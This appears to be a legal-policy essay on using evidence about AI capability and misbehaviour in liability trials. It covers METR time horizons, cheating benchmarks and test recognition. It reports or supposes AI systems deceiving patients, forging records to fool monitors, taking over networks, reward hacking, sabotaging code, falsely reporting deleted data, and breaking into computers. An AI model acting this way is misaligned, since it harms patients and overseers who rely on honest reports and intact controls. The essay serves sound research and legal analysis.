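Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes one legal and three practical criticisms of Weil's scheme. The legal criticism is that the scheme is so new that it could violate due process and would require a change across the whole of tort law. Trout also thinks that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that courts would improvise their estimates of the correlation, so the estimates would vary greatly from case to case and miss much of the available information. Finally, Trout argues that punitive damages would be such an indirect and noisy signal that developers might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than better safety.

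Weil replies to this kind of criticism that every policy on AI risk requires an estimate of the risk's size, even if it is unstated. A regulator who writes safety rules must also know which precautions work, and must decide before anything has gone wrong. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers detailed regulation, but it is less effective against Trout, who would have developers pay the government a fee, based on a survey of experts, before training a system. Trout's scheme needs the same estimate, but many experts would supply it, and developers would know the fee in advance.

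Weil defends noisy juries on the ground that a developer responds to the average award. This defense is weaker when there is a limit on what the developer can pay. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of all juries would award $1 billion and the other half $19 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer that can pay only $10 billion would expect to pay an average of $5.5 billion, little more than half of what it should.

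Weil's own example also illustrates Trout's point about lawyers. Persuading the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% instead of 0.2% would save the developer $1 billion. It could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on experts and still save money, and none of that spending would make its next system safer. The patients could not match it unless their lawyers were willing to risk their own money on the verdict.

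### Removing the warning shots

A developer that fears punitive damages could make catastrophe less likely, or it could prevent only the small failures that lead to lawsuits. Weil calls the second outcome a real danger and says the formula should therefore give heavy weight to elasticity, so that developers pay the most when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

The formula as written does not do this, because a low elasticity cancels out when every injury shares it. If damages were instead multiplied by EP alone, an elasticity of 0.2 would give each patient $4 million instead of $20 million, and the developer would gain less by preventing only this kind of fraud. But the developer would also pay for only a fifth of the risk it took.

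The formula's better protection is the total it charges. Suppose the developer trains its system to avoid frauds that sick patients would expose. The chance of a compensable failure falls from 10% to 1%, but N stays at $2 billion. If CT is the harm expected at release, the bill after a failure rises from $20 billion to $200 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $2 billion. Its only gain is lower compensatory damages, as Weil intends. If CT is the harm done, the expected bill falls from $200 million to $20 million, which gives the developer a large reward for hiding the problem.

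The limit on what a developer can pay also undermines the better version. For a developer that can pay at most $10 billion, expected punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. If the developer could eliminate small failures, it would owe no punitive damages, however dangerous its system was.

### Catastrophes that come without warning

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the scheme does not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Weil stresses that the scheme can work even if no warning shots occur, as long as developers expect them. If the threat of punitive damages made every developer careful enough, courts might never award any. But the threat does not deter a developer that is confident its system will produce no warning shots.

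Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer may take the risks more seriously than an overconfident developer, and a developer that could not find affordable coverage could not deploy its system. Insurance helps most with harms that fall within the policy's limit. If a developer has a $10 billion policy and its system has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the insurer expects to lose $20 million and would add roughly that much to the premium, even though the expected harm to the public is $2 billion.

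Weil suggests that if warning shots turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. An agency would then have to estimate the risk without a failure to learn from.

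## Measuring capability and planning horizon

A jury applying Weil's formula would need to know what the system could have done before asking what it was likely to do. Much of the public evidence on AI capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure, the task time horizon, is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate.

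### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

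AI agents (AI models with software that gives them tools) then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. METR's staff check the attempts for cheating and fit a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November results. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

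Courts could easily misread these figures. A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task the system can do, measured by how long the task takes people, not how long the system can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

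The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually check the answers. Recruiting sick people for a drug trial is very different work. METR expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work, so an expert could not assume that a system with a 27-hour horizon in programming had the same horizon in fraud. The people METR times are also new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might finish a two-hour task sooner.

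### Why the measurements are getting harder

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails. METR (2026) found in March that analysts' statistical choices mattered more as models approached the top of the range METR's tasks could measure. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the confidence interval for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

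Longer tasks are expensive to create. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Many long projects also have no answer that a computer can check. METR's November update included some of these projects. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests clearly useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

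Results from real workplaces are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

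A plaintiff's expert will probably cite METR's 27 hours, and a developer's expert will probably cite the workplace figures. Which measure is more relevant depends on what the system might have done. Breaking into a computer has a clear result that the system can check for itself, like most of METR's tasks. Keeping a fraud going among doctors and patients is messier and more like workplace tasks, although a fraud can hurt someone without meeting an employer's standards.

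### Planning horizon and persistence

A long task time horizon doesn't show a long planning horizon. An agent might finish a 27-hour programming job by fixing one error after another, while a much weaker agent might pursue a distant goal and fail at every step.

Systems also differ in persistence, which is whether they keep pursuing a goal from one session to the next. Many systems start each session with no memory of the last unless someone has given them files or stored notes. Such a system could carry out a plan lasting several weeks only if it left itself instructions, or if its circumstances led it to form the same aim in every session.

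*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence on how agents behave over many steps. It used episodes of up to 20 steps, which an agent could end by making a claim, and recorded how long each agent held off, using the statistics that medical researchers use for patients' survival. This is fairly close to measuring how long an agent will wait, but an agent can wait without having a plan, and 20 steps is short.

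*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models both a plan and the knowledge to carry it out. When models did not reason before answering, early mistakes made later ones more likely. When Qwen3 reasoned first, it was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn. The experiments tested how well models follow a long plan, which a system could do without ever forming one of its own.

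The claim of the longest planning horizon comes from early users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, who reported in Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens (pieces of words) in a single thread. If they are right, some current systems can stick to an assigned goal for a very long time. But these enthusiastic users were giving their impressions and did not measure the model's coherence.

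None of these three sources tests whether a system keeps a goal from one session to the next, so they provide little evidence on persistence. A test of the recruiting system itself would be more useful to a jury. An expert could give it a goal, end the session, open a new one with the same files and see whether it resumed work without a reminder. A jury could also infer that the system's aims went beyond recruiting patients if the logs showed that it had copied itself to an outside server or left notes about what to do after the clinical trial.

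### Turning a horizon into a probability

Jurors need a probability, and a horizon is a length of time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one into the other. Suppose a long task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and the risk of failure is the same for every hour of human work. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

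chance of success = 2^(−task length ÷ horizon)

A system succeeds half the time on a task as long as its horizon, a quarter of the time on a task twice that long, and an eighth of the time on a task three times that long. A system with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 100-hour plan about 8% of the time, because 100 ÷ 27 is about 3.7 and 2^(−3.7) is about 0.08. A system with a one-hour horizon would complete a ten-hour plan about 0.1% of the time.

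The formula does well on some short tasks. It implies that the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, which are about 55 minutes for 50% success and 20 minutes for 80%. The formula gives 18 minutes for 80% success.

The constant-failure-rate formula is less accurate for longer tasks. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so they should have completed about 21% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. They completed 35%. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks, so they should have completed about 5% of the longer ones, but they completed 13%. The longer tasks may have been different kinds of work, but the formula's predictions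 were too low in both months.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later conclusion that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Other researchers have modeled this by raising (task length ÷ horizon) to a power k, where k is 1 if the rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls. Zhao reports that one analysis found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. The last row of the table uses the kind of curve METR fits, with a slope of 0.8 that Zhao uses for illustration:

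| Assumption about failure | 27-hour system, 100-hour plan | One-hour system, 10-hour plan |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 8% | 0.1% |
| Rate falls slowly (k = 0.9) | 11% | 0.4% |
| Rate falls faster (k = 0.6) | 22% | 6% |
| METR's type of curve, slope 0.8 | 26% | 14% |

The answers differ by a factor of about three for the 27-hour system but by a factor of 140 for the one-hour system, because the one-hour system's plan is ten times as long as its horizon.

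Zhao argues that a horizon curve cannot show which assumption is right, because a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate. Suppose an agent has a 100-hour horizon on half of all tasks and a 10-hour horizon on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each kind. Its overall horizon is 26 hours, and it completes 25% of 100-hour tasks, where Ord's formula would give 7%. But the 25% is an average of 50% on the first kind and 0.1% on the second. A jury deciding whether the agent could have carried out a particular 100-hour cyberattack would need to know which kind of task the attack was, and it can't learn that from the overall horizon.

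Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether an agent's failure rate is constant. If it is, the agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. Zhao found that five leading models in METR's older data succeeded twice in a row more often than a constant rate would predict. This could mean that their failure rate rose during a task, the opposite of Ord's later view, or that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI system. In METR's newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

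The formula is useful in court for rough comparisons and for challenging an expert who treats a 27-hour horizon as proof that a system could do anything. Courts should not treat it as decisive when the plan is many times longer than the horizon. If the developer has kept the model, an expert can test it on the relevant task in an isolated copy of the real setting.

### One aim and three levels of capability

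Suppose three versions of the recruiting system share the misaligned aim of completing the drug trial regardless of what anyone else wants. Their planning horizons are 1 hour, 27 hours and 216 hours. The longest is three doublings beyond the horizon of the best public models of November 2026, or about 11 months of progress at METR's doubling rate.

Each version might pursue the aim in three ways. It could lie to a patient, which we can treat as a 15-minute task. It could forge safety records and fool the monitoring system, which might take a person ten hours. Or it could break into the drug company's network and lock out anyone who tried to stop the trial, which might take 100 hours. The table gives the chance that each version would succeed if it tried. The first figure comes from Ord's formula and the second from a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.8.

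| Horizon | Lie to a patient | Forge records and fool the monitor | Take over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% / 75% | 0.1% / 14% | Near 0% / 2% |
| 27 hours | 99% / 98% | 77% / 69% | 8% / 26% |
| 216 hours | 99.9% / 99.6% | 97% / 92% | 73% / 65% |

All three versions could have injured the first patient, so the jury could infer little from that injury alone about which version caused it. The forged records are much better evidence of capability, because on either curve the weakest version would probably have failed to produce them. But none of the percentages measures how likely the system was to try, and estimating that requires a different kind of test.

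The risk isn't proportional to the horizon. Under Ord's formula, lengthening the horizon from 1 hour to 27 makes the forgery almost 800 times more likely to succeed. Lengthening it eightfold, from 27 hours to 216, raises the chance by only a quarter, because the system already succeeded most of the time at 27 hours.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also do not reflect equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

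Some serious harms don't require a long planning horizon. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could solve them in parallel. Similarly, sending a thousand fraudulent messages is a short task repeated a thousand times, so a system with a one-hour horizon could do it.

### What determines the size of the loss

The damage also depends on what the company allowed the system to do. Even the weakest version of the recruiting system could do a great deal of harm if it can contact patients directly and change their medical records, while the strongest version may injure nobody if it can only draft messages for an employee to approve.

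The number of copies, the time before someone notices and the chance of undoing the damage can matter as much as capability. Suppose one copy deceives two patients a day, each loses $100,000, and the company discovers the fraud after 50 days. The loss is 100 patients and $10 million. Changing the circumstances one at a time gives these figures:

| Circumstances | Patients injured | Lasting loss |
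|---|---|---|
| One copy, found after 50 days | 100 | $10 million |
| Twenty copies, found after 50 days | 2,000 | $200 million |
| Twenty copies, found after 5 days | 200 | $20 million |
| Twenty copies, found after 5 days, and treatment undoes half the loss | 200 | $10 million |

Capability affects some of these figures indirectly. A system that could fool the monitor for twice as long would injure twice as many patients, up to the number eligible for the trial. If only 400 people were eligible, the loss could not exceed $40 million, however capable the system was. The maximum loss would be higher for a system with access to a bank or a water supply.

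Extra copies can also make a difficult plan more likely to succeed. If a system has an 8% chance of taking over a network, ten independent attempts would give it a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. But copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, and more attempts at those tasks would not have helped. A failed attack may also alert the people who can stop the next one.

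### Hacking ability as a matter of degree

Hacking shows why a jury can't sort AI systems into safe and dangerous ones. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of finding flaws in simple code and attacking a power grid, and a system that could break into a hospital running outdated software would fall between the two. Even finding flaws can be dangerous when the software is important. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's April 2026 statement that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Knowing about such flaws can help criminals attack the software as well as help its makers fix it.

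Suppose a developer's tests show that a model would succeed 99% of the time at finding a flaw in simple code, 60% of the time at breaking into the hospital and 1% of the time at disabling the grid. If it succeeded, the losses would be $10,000, $50 million and $100 billion, respectively. If the model attempted each one once, the expected losses would be $9,900, $30 million and $1 billion. The grid attack accounts for about 97% of the total expected loss, even though the model would almost certainly fail at it. A developer that told the jury its model "could not" attack a power grid, because the model had failed 99 of 100 tests, would therefore have left out most of the risk.

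A 1% rate is also hard to establish by testing. If the true rate were 1%, a developer that ran 100 tests would see no successes about 37% of the time.

### Measuring what a system adds

In many of the feared catastrophes, people use AI to do something terrible. The relevant capability in these cases is how much the system adds to what those people could have done without it. A high score on a biology exam doesn't measure this, because textbooks may contain the same information and laboratory work requires practical skill.

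*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. The researchers registered their methods in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Help from the AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

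This design suits a court because it resembles the but-for test of causation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average except for their access to the AI, so a difference in their success is good evidence of what the AI added. If a terrorist had used one of these models, the developer could cite the experiment to argue that the terrorist would have done as well without the model.

But a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the AI had no effect. Suppose 5 of 76 novices had succeeded without AI and 10 of 77 with it. The success rate would have nearly doubled, but in groups that small the difference could easily be due to chance. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might benefit more or less from the same model. The trial used models from mid-2025, about a year before OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices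 create known biological threats.

A related design compares two AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot on one task, but the same design would be useful where a developer argues that criminals could have used another developer's model. An expert could assign people to use either the defendant's model or the best alternative available at the time, and compare their results.

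### Fixing the evidence to a date

Weil would judge the risk as of the decision to train or deploy the system, but the trial may come much later. If the best systems' horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times in the 18 months after deployment. At a trial held then, the best systems would have horizons 32 times as long as when the defendant released its model.

Jurors will be familiar with the AI systems available at the time of trial. Suppose the best of these have a 27-hour horizon, while the best systems 18 months earlier had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Under Ord's formula, the newer systems would complete the ten-hour forgery 77% of the time and the older ones about 0.03% of the time. A juror who assumed the defendant's model was like the assistant on their phone could greatly overestimate its abilities.

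Working backward from the trend is a poor substitute for measuring the model itself, partly because the result depends on which doubling time is used. METR (2026) found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which implies a sixfold change over 18 months. The rise from about 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling every 4.2 months, or a 19-fold change over 18 months. Individual models also depart from the trend. Working back from 27 hours with the 3.6-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 1 hour and 20 minutes for August 2025, when METR added GPT-5 to its list, but METR measured GPT-5's horizon as about an hour longer.

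Measurements of a single model also change. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. An expert therefore needs to state which set of tasks a horizon comes from, which exact model was tested, and what tools it had. If the developer updated the model or gave it new tools after release, evidence about the original version may not describe the one that injured the patients.

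A test done after the injury can still show what the original model could do on the day of its release, provided the expert gives the model only the tools people had at the time.

METR doesn't test every model, so some have no published horizon. In mid-2026 its list lacked several major models, including GPT-5.5. For such a model, an expert might estimate the horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Naam describes a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. But Naam finds that such estimates are 33 times higher than the figure from OpenAI's own workplace and 41 times higher than the figure from Google's. The developer's internal test reports would usually be better evidence, because they are dated and can show what the company knew when it released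 the model.

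## Testing how often a system misbehaves

Capability tests might show that the recruiting system could deceive patients, but not how likely it was to try. Researchers measure this propensity by repeatedly putting a system in the same situation, where it has a chance to misbehave, and counting how often it does.

### How a propensity test works

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gives an agent an assignment that calls for honest work, plants a clue to a way of cheating, and defines in advance which act counts as cheating. In one scenario, the agent must work out from a photograph where the photographer was standing, and the image file contains a pointer to another file with the correct coordinates. Noticing the pointer does not count as cheating, but trying to open the second file does, even if the attempt fails.

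An AI model or a simpler program then scores each run. In most of the test's categories, the rate is the share of runs with any cheating, so a run in which the agent cheats five times counts once.

An expert could test the recruiting system in the same way, with simulated patients who hesitate to join and a deadline that the system will miss if it is honest. The parties would probably disagree about which runs to count as misbehavior. The patients' expert might count every run in which the system left out a side effect, while the developer's expert might count only outright lies. The first rule could easily produce a rate several times higher than the second, so jurors need to hear the rule before the rate.

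Scoring also produces errors. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked an AI judge against human reviewers on programming tasks and found it highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Evaluators at NIST, the US government's standards institute, had people confirm every case of successful cheating they reported, but warn that their software may have missed others. Checking only the reported cases removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases, so the resulting rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

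### What recent tests have found

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs.

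Three of the models also appear in *CheatBench*, which Phan and colleagues published in September:

| Model | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Cheating rate, *CheatBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Both tests support the claim that Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two models. But they rank the other two in opposite order, and the rate for Opus 5.5 is almost three times as high in one test as in the other. An expert who told a jury that a model "cheats 4% of the time" would be leaving out the test conditions, which the rate depends on.

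How often a system misbehaves can depend more on the conditions than on the model. Phan and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of runs when playing board games and in 100% when preparing documents for clients. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time with its maker's harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 97% of the time with a general-purpose one. In the drug-trial case, an expert's reconstruction should therefore use the drug company's harness.

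More capable systems don't always cheat more. Phan and colleagues did find that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer of the planted clues than newer models and acted on a smaller share of those they found. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found no clear trend between capability and cheating in its own hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and attributes much of the variation to how developers trained their models. A jury therefore can't infer a system's propensity to cheat from its task time horizon. The institute adds that a constant rate of cheating could still become more dangerous as models improve, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

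### Studies that look for any failure at all

Some studies set out only to show that a failure is possible. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers. They found at least ten significant security breaches. One agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, it handed over the number along with bank and medical details. Another disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret and reported that it had deleted the secret, although the secret was still in the mailbox.

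These findings could help a plaintiff prove that a failure was foreseeable. For example, a developer that later sold an email agent could hardly claim that nobody had imagined such an agent leaking private data. But the findings can't help a jury decide how likely a leak was, because the researchers were trying to cause failures, not estimate their rate. The same is true of the four case studies that Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarized in July 2026, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI systems.

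Even a very large number of attempts may not measure a system's propensity to misbehave. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave, and 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. That rate depends on the attackers' skill. Nobody asked the recruiting system to lie, so knowing how well it resists attack would do little to help the jury understand why it lied.

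### From one run to a whole deployment

A small rate per run can add up to near certainty over many runs. If r is the rate per run and n is the number of independent runs, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − r)^n.

With a 0.8% rate and 500 runs, this is 1 − 0.992^500, or about 98%.

| Rate per run | At least one failure in 100 runs | At least one failure in 500 runs | Average number of failures in 500 runs |
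|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 98% | Nearly 100% | 20.5 |
| 0.8% | 55% | 98% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 0.05 |

The average number of failures is often more useful to a jury than the chance of at least one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports experiments in which simple changes that made cheating harder reduced its rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Over 500 runs, the chance of at least one failure would barely change, from nearly 100% to 98%, but the average number of failures would fall from about 32 to 4. If each failure injured one person, the average number of people hurt would fall by the same amount.

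The formula also assumes that every run gives the system an opportunity to misbehave. Testers build one into each scenario, but a real agent may do many tasks in which it would gain nothing by cheating. If only one task in 50 offered a comparable opportunity, 500 tasks would include about ten, and a system that misbehaves in 0.8% of them would have an 8% chance of misbehaving at least once. The developer would argue that such opportunities are rare. The patients could cite Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents meet them "many times a day in ordinary work". The drug company's own logs would be better evidence than either side's general claim.

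An average failure rate also doesn't show which scenarios produce the failures. A rate of 0.8% across 25 equally weighted scenarios could come from a 20% rate in one scenario and none in the other 24. At those rates, a deployment that involved the first scenario ten times would have an 89% chance of at least one failure, while one that never involved it would have no failures. Jurors should therefore see the results for the scenarios closest to the plaintiff's case.

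As with reruns, more runs give a more precise estimate of the failure rate. Two failures in 250 runs and 80 failures in 10,000 runs both give a rate of 0.8%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 2.9% for the 250 runs and 0.6% to 1.0% for the 10,000.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the developer of the recruiting system ran 300 tests before release and saw no deception. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tests are therefore good evidence that the rate was no higher than about 1%, but they can't rule out lower rates. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this limit, so 3,000 clean runs would rule out rates above about 0.1%.

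The patients' expert could misuse the same figure by telling jurors that the tests showed a 1% risk. The tests showed only that a rate slightly below 1% was hard to rule out. At a true rate of 0.23%, the developer would have had an even chance of seeing no failures, and the true rate might have been zero. The 5% cutoff is also a scientific convention, and it is stricter than the civil standard of proof. Jurors must decide which rate is more likely than not, which requires other evidence about the system.

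Repeating the same scenario adds less information than it seems to. If the 300 runs were 25 scenarios repeated 12 times each, and the system always behaved the same way within a scenario, the developer would effectively have only 25 observations. The system could then still deceive people in up to 11% of similar situations.

No feasible number of runs is enough for catastrophes. The earlier made-up table for Weil's formula included a 1% chance that the system, if capable, would help terrorists build a bioweapon at some point during its whole deployment. If the system would have a million opportunities to help, that is a rate of about one in 100 million per opportunity. The developer would need about 300 million clean runs to rule out a higher rate, which would cost $300 million even at $1 a run.

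The runs would also have to include whatever situation triggers the behavior. For the patient system that Weil describes, that would mean a convincing opportunity to escape human control. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate of cheating on easy tasks may not hold on difficult ones.

### Whether minor cheating predicts serious harm

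Serious misconduct is too rare to count directly, so experts may try to infer its frequency from milder misconduct. In the report that TechRadar quotes, Gray Swan treats cheating on low-stakes tasks as a sign of larger problems where more is at stake.

In some experiments, models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in more serious ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to hide its aims and sabotaged code that researchers had asked it to write for the study. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to cheat where the harm was minor. Successful cheating on tasks involving serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%.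 The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may partly have been repeating a pattern they had just learned.

Both experiments show that training a model to cheat can make it behave worse in other ways. A jury can't use them to work out how much more dangerous a model that cheats 4% of the time is than one that cheats 1% of the time. In Anthropic's experiment, telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the deception and sabotage. Two models could therefore cheat equally often on programming tasks but differ greatly in how likely they are to do something worse.

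Thaman's changes to the test environment removed opportunities to cheat without changing the model, so precautions of that kind would probably have a low elasticity in Weil's formula. Retraining that made the model more honest in general would have a higher elasticity, but nobody has measured either elasticity for a catastrophe.

### Artificial scenarios

A developer will object that test scenarios are contrived. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, both stressed that the results did not necessarily reflect real-world use. Tests that plant opportunities to misbehave tend to overstate the rate of misbehavior per task, because ordinary work contains fewer such opportunities. Small changes in a test's wording can also change the results greatly. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the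 instructions in a chess scenario, telling the agent to show its ability against other players instead of to beat the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply.

The patients can answer that many tests are too easy or too explicit about what the system must not do. Phan and colleagues found that adding an instruction such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially, though not reliably. Real users seldom give such instructions because they take honesty for granted. A developer that tested its system only with such warnings would probably underestimate how often the system cheats without them.

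### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail the engineer and gave an ethical reason. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the model's written reasoning did not mention a test, but readings of its internal activity included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, such readings showed test recognition more than 5% of the time, though the model seldom mentioned it.

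The patients would argue that the system behaved well only because it suspected a test, so its true rate of misconduct was higher than the tests showed. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research found some support for this. Covert misconduct increased when they removed signs of test awareness from models' written reasoning and decreased when they added such signs.

Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what their evaluators want. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, perhaps because they had misjudged what the tests were for. Phan and colleagues also found that agents cheated no less often in runs where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. An expert who raised the measured rate of misbehavior only because the model had recognized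 the test would therefore be guessing.

It is better to compare test results with logs from real use. OpenAI found models that scored better on its test also tended to do better in real use, though the rates in the test differed from those in real use. Jurors could therefore trust a test's ranking of two models by safety more than the exact rates it gives for them. Comparing models this way would help the patients if the developer had a safer model and chose to supply the riskier one.

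### Tests without the usual safeguards

Developers often remove safeguards before testing to learn what the model itself will do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately switched off cyber safeguards in the security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computers. A test run this way probably overstates how often a customer's product will misbehave if that product has the safeguards.

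The size of the correction depends on how well the safeguards work. If a model attempts to cheat in 4.1% of runs and safeguards block nine attempts in ten, cheating succeeds in 0.41% of runs, which still gives an 87% chance of at least one success in 500 runs. The patients' expert would add that safeguards may miss the most sophisticated attempts, which could do the most harm. No correction applies if a developer uses a model for its own work without those safeguards.

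The developer may go further and blame the test setup for everything. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's summary of a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic attributed such incidents to misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both a security failure and two alignment problems, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both causes can be real, because a missing safeguard explains why the model could reach other people's computers but not why it broke into them.

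### Copies that fail together

The arithmetic for 500 runs assumes that failures are independent, but an unusual instruction or a faulty update could make many copies of one model fail at once.

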